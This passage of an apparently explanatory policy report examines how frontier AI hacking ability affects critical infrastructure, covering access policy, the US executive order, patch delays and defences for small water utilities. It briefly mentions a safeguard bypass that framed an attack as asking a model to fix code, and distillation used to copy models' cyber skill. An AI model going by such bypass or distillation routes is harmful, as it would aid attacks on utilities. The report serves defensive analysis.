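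GPT-6 Astra, which can take over the hardened Zero Energy network, came out in September 2026. If open-weight models continue to lag by three to eight months, one with similar ability would appear between December 2026 and May 2027. The later end seems more likely because Zero Energy tests some of the skills where Kimi K3 was weakest. But this rough estimate is based on very few models, and a single good release could make it wrong.

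Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, could shorten the lag. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities this way. When Fable 5's classifiers detected signs of distillation, they passed the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. OpenAI also strengthened its protections for the GPT-6.2 models. Blocking answers about hacking would not be enough if cyber skill comes largely from general programming skill, as Anthropic believes. A competitor could then collect millions of harmless programming answers and use them to train a model that is better at breaking into computers.

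### Restricted or wide access

The best argument for restricted access is that it gives defenders a head start. A flaw in a widely used program can affect thousands of utilities, and the program's maker can fix it once for all of them. If only the maker has a model that can find the flaw, a few months may be enough time to fix it.

People who favor wide access can reply that the companies given early access through Glasswing were mostly large and already had good security teams. The manager of a small water utility might never have heard of the program. Anthropic says that Glasswing has not yet reduced cyber risk enough. But a small utility can benefit without using the model, because larger companies maintain the software it runs. Finding the flaws that only the utility can fix, such as a default password on a controller, doesn't require a frontier model.

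OpenAI's main argument for wider access is that approved defenders should have strong models before attackers do, because it expects attackers to use AI at greater speed and scale. The open-weight lag supports this argument, because a defender who waits eight months for access may get it at the same time as attackers. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in wider access. According to Forlini, it sees sales of defensive tools as a critical source of revenue.

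Wide access also gives attackers more chances to get around the safeguards, and many of those attackers could not have run a good open-weight model themselves. A defender who finds a flaw still has to install a fix, while an attacker needs only one plant that hasn't installed it. For abilities like building working exploits, it is probably better to limit access to software makers and infrastructure defenders for a short period, then open it broadly with vetting. The case for wide access is stronger for reviewing and repairing code, because the work is common and refusals harm many legitimate users. The Amazon dispute shows how hard it is to separate these two kinds of ability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique in that dispute as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

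### What governments require or request

In the United States, developers don't need permission to release a model. In his executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump asked for their cooperation instead. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defense agency CISA had 60 days to set up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for developers of such models.

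Trump's AI executive order encourages developers to give the government and certain critical infrastructure operators access to models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days. Thirty days is plenty of time for testers to run a model on a cyber range, but an operator that can patch its plant only during planned outages could do little in that time.

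Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the NSA's director decides which models the testing may cover, and that the order gives no details of the safety tests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the government may build on the voluntary testing that the Commerce Department's center already does. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that the order states that it creates no licensing or approval requirement. California's law and the European code of practice go further by requiring developers to assess and document risks, but neither requires a license before each release.

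The US government could still force a company to act after the order. Ten days later, on June 12, it responded to the Amazon report by using export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the government's action an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

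The suspension also cut off US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which the restricted release was meant to help. They got Mythos 5 back only after the government approved them on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. According to Anthropic, government testers who examined both the old and new safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong.

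Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass should not be enough to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users. Its own tests suggest that the order was an overreaction, but the company was defending its product, and the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. That seems better than the arrangement in June, when a voluntary testing framework was followed by an order that took effect immediately. Such a process would also let utilities that rely on a model for defense find out in advance what might cause them to lose it.

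## Estimating how fast operators can close the gaps

Restricting a dangerous model delays most attackers by perhaps three to eight months, if open-weight models keep catching up at their recent rate. Whether that is long enough depends on how fast utilities and their suppliers can fix the weaknesses such a model would exploit. The same model is a much smaller threat to a utility that fixes flaws within a month than to one that leaves them open for half a year, so assessors have to estimate how fast defenders can fix flaws as well as how capable the model is.

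### Finding, patching and installing

A flaw is fixed only after somebody finds it, the software's maker writes a patch, and each owner installs it. These delays are separate because different people cause them. A researcher with a better AI model can find flaws sooner, but can't make a plant schedule an earlier outage to install the patch.

AI has shortened the search for flaws more than the other steps. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks Anthropic's count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The total rose from 26,153 on September 8 to 37,966 on November 2, or about 215 a day. Many of these findings may be wrong or duplicates, so people have to check them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that staff had checked about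 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws in six months. At that pace, checking the other 23,000 would take almost two more years.

Patches have come much more slowly. By November 2, maintainers of open-source programs had fixed 217 of the confirmed flaws reported to them, and Anthropic's public ledger did not yet list the other 4,866 as fixed (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). By the end of the month, they had patched 629 of 5,087, or 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The two tallies cover almost the same number of flaws, so better record-keeping may explain much of the increase.

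Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before the company makes it public, starting in January 2027. The company argues that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so flaws no longer stay secret for 90 days. That is probably right, but some maintainers have already missed the 90-day deadline.

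Installation adds weeks or months. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found a median of 43 days to patch a flaw that attackers are known to use, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Moody's, the credit rating company, found a median of 87 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Both figures cover organizations in general and flaws that deserve priority, so a plant that must wait for an outage will often take longer.

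*Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 86 to 97 percent of the serious flaws still open at 1,293 firms were more than 90 days old. This shows that firms leave some flaws open for a very long time, but it is a poor measure of how quickly they usually fix them, because it excludes flaws they have already fixed. If a firm fixed 90 of every 100 flaws within a week and never fixed the other 10, about 92 percent of its open flaws would be more than 90 days old after three years.

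### How long a flaw stays open

Suppose a utility installs updates every T days, and that attackers need e days to build an exploit after a flaw and its patch become public. Flaws become public at random times in the cycle. A flaw does no harm if the next update comes within e days. The chance that it comes later is (T − e)/T, and in those cases the flaw stays exploitable for (T − e)/2 days on average. The average exposure per flaw is therefore

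(T − e)² / (2T)

as long as e is less than T. With updates every 180 days and exploits that take 60 days, this is 120² / 360, or 40 days. If exploits take two days, it is 88 days.

| Time between updates | Average exposure if exploits take 60 days | Average exposure if exploits take 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 127 days | 181 days |
| 180 days | 40 days | 88 days |
| 30 days | 0 days | 13 days |
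| 7 days | 0 days | 2 days |

A faster exploit added only 17 percent to the exposure in the earlier example, where the water works would patch a single flaw 200 days later. But it more than doubles the average exposure over a whole 180-day cycle, because flaws published in the last 60 days before an update used to cause none.

The number of flaws matters as well. If 20 flaws a year affect the utility, an average of 20 × 88 / 365, or 4.8, are open to attack at any moment, compared with 2.2 when exploits took 60 days to appear. If AI also doubles the number of flaws that become public, the average rises to 9.6, though updating every 30 days would reduce it to 1.4. If the maker takes 60 days to publish a patch after the flaw becomes public, average exposure on the 180-day cycle rises from 88 to 148 days.

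For new flaws, an assessor should assume that attackers will start exploiting them within days rather than months. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examined 1,656 flaws in a catalog kept by CISA and found a median of 272 days between a flaw's publication and confirmation that attackers had used it. That figure surely overstates the delay, because CISA started the catalog in 2021 and added many older flaws, and because an attack may happen long before CISA confirms it.

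Still, almost 13 percent of the flaws in Heaton's figures entered the catalog on or before the day they were published, so even a utility that updated every week could have been too late. Another 47 percent entered it more than a year after publication, so old flaws remain worth fixing.

A utility can also install urgent patches sooner than others. Security researchers and software makers published more than 93,000 flaws in 2026 up to early November. But in Verizon's data, the median organization had only 16 flaws to patch in 2025 that were known to be used by attackers, up from 11 the year before. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, likewise find that real attacks concentrate on a small share of flaws. A plant might manage a few extra short outages a year to patch those flaws and leave the rest until its regular update.

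### What AI has done for defenders

In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which AI systems had to find and repair software flaws without human help. According to the technology news site TechInformed, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They could repair most of what they found, at least in a contest where organizers could check the patches and nobody depended on the software.

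Project Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in real programs by early June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). The 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger are a poor measure of the whole project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger covers only open-source software and leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly.

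VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws are not very useful to attackers. The count is equally consistent with defenders having fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the aim of the project.

The complaint about the quality of the reports is more convincing. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Security researchers have examined curl for years, so new flaws in it may be unusually hard to find. But a volunteer who has to reject three reports for every real flaw has less time to write patches.

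The British government has used AI to search its own systems for flaws. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that government hackathons had found more than 400 by June 2026. A larger trial, Project Dromos, then found 1,352 weaknesses in 18 departments, an average of about 75 each. The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) revealed the result on December 1. A government that controls both the search and the systems can skip some of the handovers that slow open-source repairs, but the number of weaknesses found doesn't show how fast the departments fixed them.

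### Whether defenders win in the end

The optimistic argument is that software makers can search their code for flaws before they release it, and that one repair protects every customer who installs it, even if an attacker later finds the same flaw. If a program has a limited number of flaws, defenders should eventually find most of those that an attacker's model could find.

One way to estimate how many flaws remain in a program is to compare what separate searches find. Suppose defenders find 100 flaws, and attackers using a different model also find 100, of which 50 are the same. If the searches are independent, the defenders have found about half of the flaws that such models can find, so there are roughly 200 in total. If only five are the same, there are about 2,000, and fixing 100 barely helps. Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery as models improve, which supports the optimistic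 view that defenders can find most of these flaws. But models tend to find the easy flaws first, so this method probably underestimates how many remain.

Events up to September 2026 also gave some support to this view. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. But *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC has seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. Those attacks used familiar weaknesses, so the attackers benefited mainly from owners who had not applied available fixes.

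Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, explains why defenders can't automate as freely as attackers. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and a failed attempt may have no consequences. A defender's agent works on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, and it often has no clear way to tell whether it succeeded. A person therefore has to approve many of its actions. The case against automating freely is even stronger at a plant, as the 2008 update at the Hatch nuclear plant showed.

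Some plant equipment will also never receive another patch. Anthropic accepts that its new deadlines often can't be met for flaws in infrastructure software, and promises to agree on a timeline with the vendor. But plants also run ordinary software, to which the normal deadlines apply. Anthropic will now wait 30 days after a patch appears, instead of 45, before it shares full technical details. For a utility that updates every 180 days, this lowers the chance of updating before the details are shared from one in four to one in six.

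Staffing may be the biggest problem. Kramer and colleagues count about 45,000 American water systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer, and report that about 80 percent of all US water systems lack even basic cyber hygiene. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has no clear power to impose broad cybersecurity rules on water systems. It tried to do so in 2023 by reinterpreting existing rules, but backed down after opposition and legal challenges.

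Two think tanks expect defenders to face a dangerous transition rather than a permanent disadvantage. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI can transform defense if governments and companies act quickly, but warns of severe vulnerability until they do. It notes that the best results so far come from controlled or pilot settings. RUSI, a British defense institute, expects that once both sides have similar tools, the contest will move to areas where people still make a difference, including attacks on physical equipment. If so, better software could make plants relatively more attractive targets.

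The optimists are probably right about browsers and operating systems, whose makers can repair millions of machines with automatic updates. Infrastructure looks like an exception for at least the next few years, mainly because finding a flaw sooner doesn't help much when nobody is available to install the patch. Many of the worst weaknesses are also simple, such as a default password, which a visiting technician could fix without waiting for a patch.

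### Official advice and help for utilities

On December 1, 2026, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results with new advice in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely out of date and expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* lists the priorities. Organizations should first remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it, then patch what remains "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor it continuously. They should take offline any internet-facing system they can't scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume an intruder may already be inside. The NCSC also recommends stronger login methods, tested backups and incident response practice.

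The NCSC acknowledges that none of this is new. Patching within hours is reasonable for a remote-login server at the edge of a utility's network, but unrealistic for a controller that keeps water flowing. The advice on disconnecting equipment is therefore more important for most plants.

After the summer's attacks on water systems, US agencies gave similar advice about disconnection and passwords. The federal government also set up a pilot program with Texas in which security companies find and fix weaknesses at no cost to utilities. A Senate bill would set security standards for water systems and provide $600 million a year, or about $12,000 a year per system if spread evenly over about 50,000 systems.

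If a technician needed two days per system, including travel, covering the 45,000 small systems would take 90,000 working days, or about 400 technicians working for a year. At $200,000 per technician, that would cost $80 million. This estimate is invented and leaves out new equipment and later visits, but it suggests that basic repairs are affordable. However, Kramer and colleagues think the current efforts don't address the underlying causes. A single visit also would not give a utility anyone to maintain its defenses.

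The US government's Gold Eagle program is supposed to coordinate the handling of AI-discovered flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, experts told Geller (2026) that the program's promises were overblown but that it could help organizations decide what to patch first. A small utility might find a short, reliable list of what to patch first more useful than a powerful model. Industry bodies such as E-ISAC for electricity and WaterISAC for water already pass warnings to their members.

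Besides its program for defenders of operational technology (OT), Anthropic offers a free scanner to the open-source projects that supply much of the software utilities use. Maintainers must check the findings themselves, so the bottleneck may move from finding flaws to checking them. Britain is also building Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon cautions that such agents cannot yet be relied on.

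### Protecting what nobody can patch

Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* quotes Paul Chichester of the NCSC as saying, "We can't patch everything." When a utility can't patch a flaw, it can still make the flaw harder for attackers to reach or limit how long an attack interrupts service.

Disconnecting a PLC from the internet is the cheapest way to keep remote attackers from reaching it. If the PLC at the imaginary water works has no route to the internet, an attacker abroad can't log in with its default password. This is less convenient, since the firm that installed the system would have to drive out at night or ask the operator to open a connection for an hour.

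If a connection has to stay, a utility can rely on segmentation, such as the firewalls and buffer zone described in the first section. Suppose the remote-login server and the firewall in front of the plant each have one new flaw per 180-day cycle, and exploits appear immediately. If the utility updates both on the same day, both are open to attack at the same time about 33 percent of the time. Updating them three months apart reduces that to about 21 percent with the same number of updates. Segmentation also gives defenders more chances to notice an intruder. *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, from New Zealand's cyber agency, NCSC New Zealand, treats controls that detect and contain intrusions as the best defense while new vulnerabilities are still being discovered.

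Manual operation works even against a zero-day if the equipment is intact and somebody knows how to run it. Ukrainian operators restored power this way within hours in 2015. Pendleton and colleagues warn that AI will gradually displace workers and leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene. A utility that uses AI to reduce its night staff should therefore check that the remaining staff can still run the pumps by hand.

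Chichester considers exercises the most useful single step an organization can take. They also let an assessor measure how long recovery takes. The imaginary water works has a tank that holds 24 hours of water, so its staff need to be able to reload the PLC from a backup, or start the pump by hand, within that time. If practice cuts recovery from 30 hours to 20, customers don't lose water, however quickly the attacker's model found the flaw.
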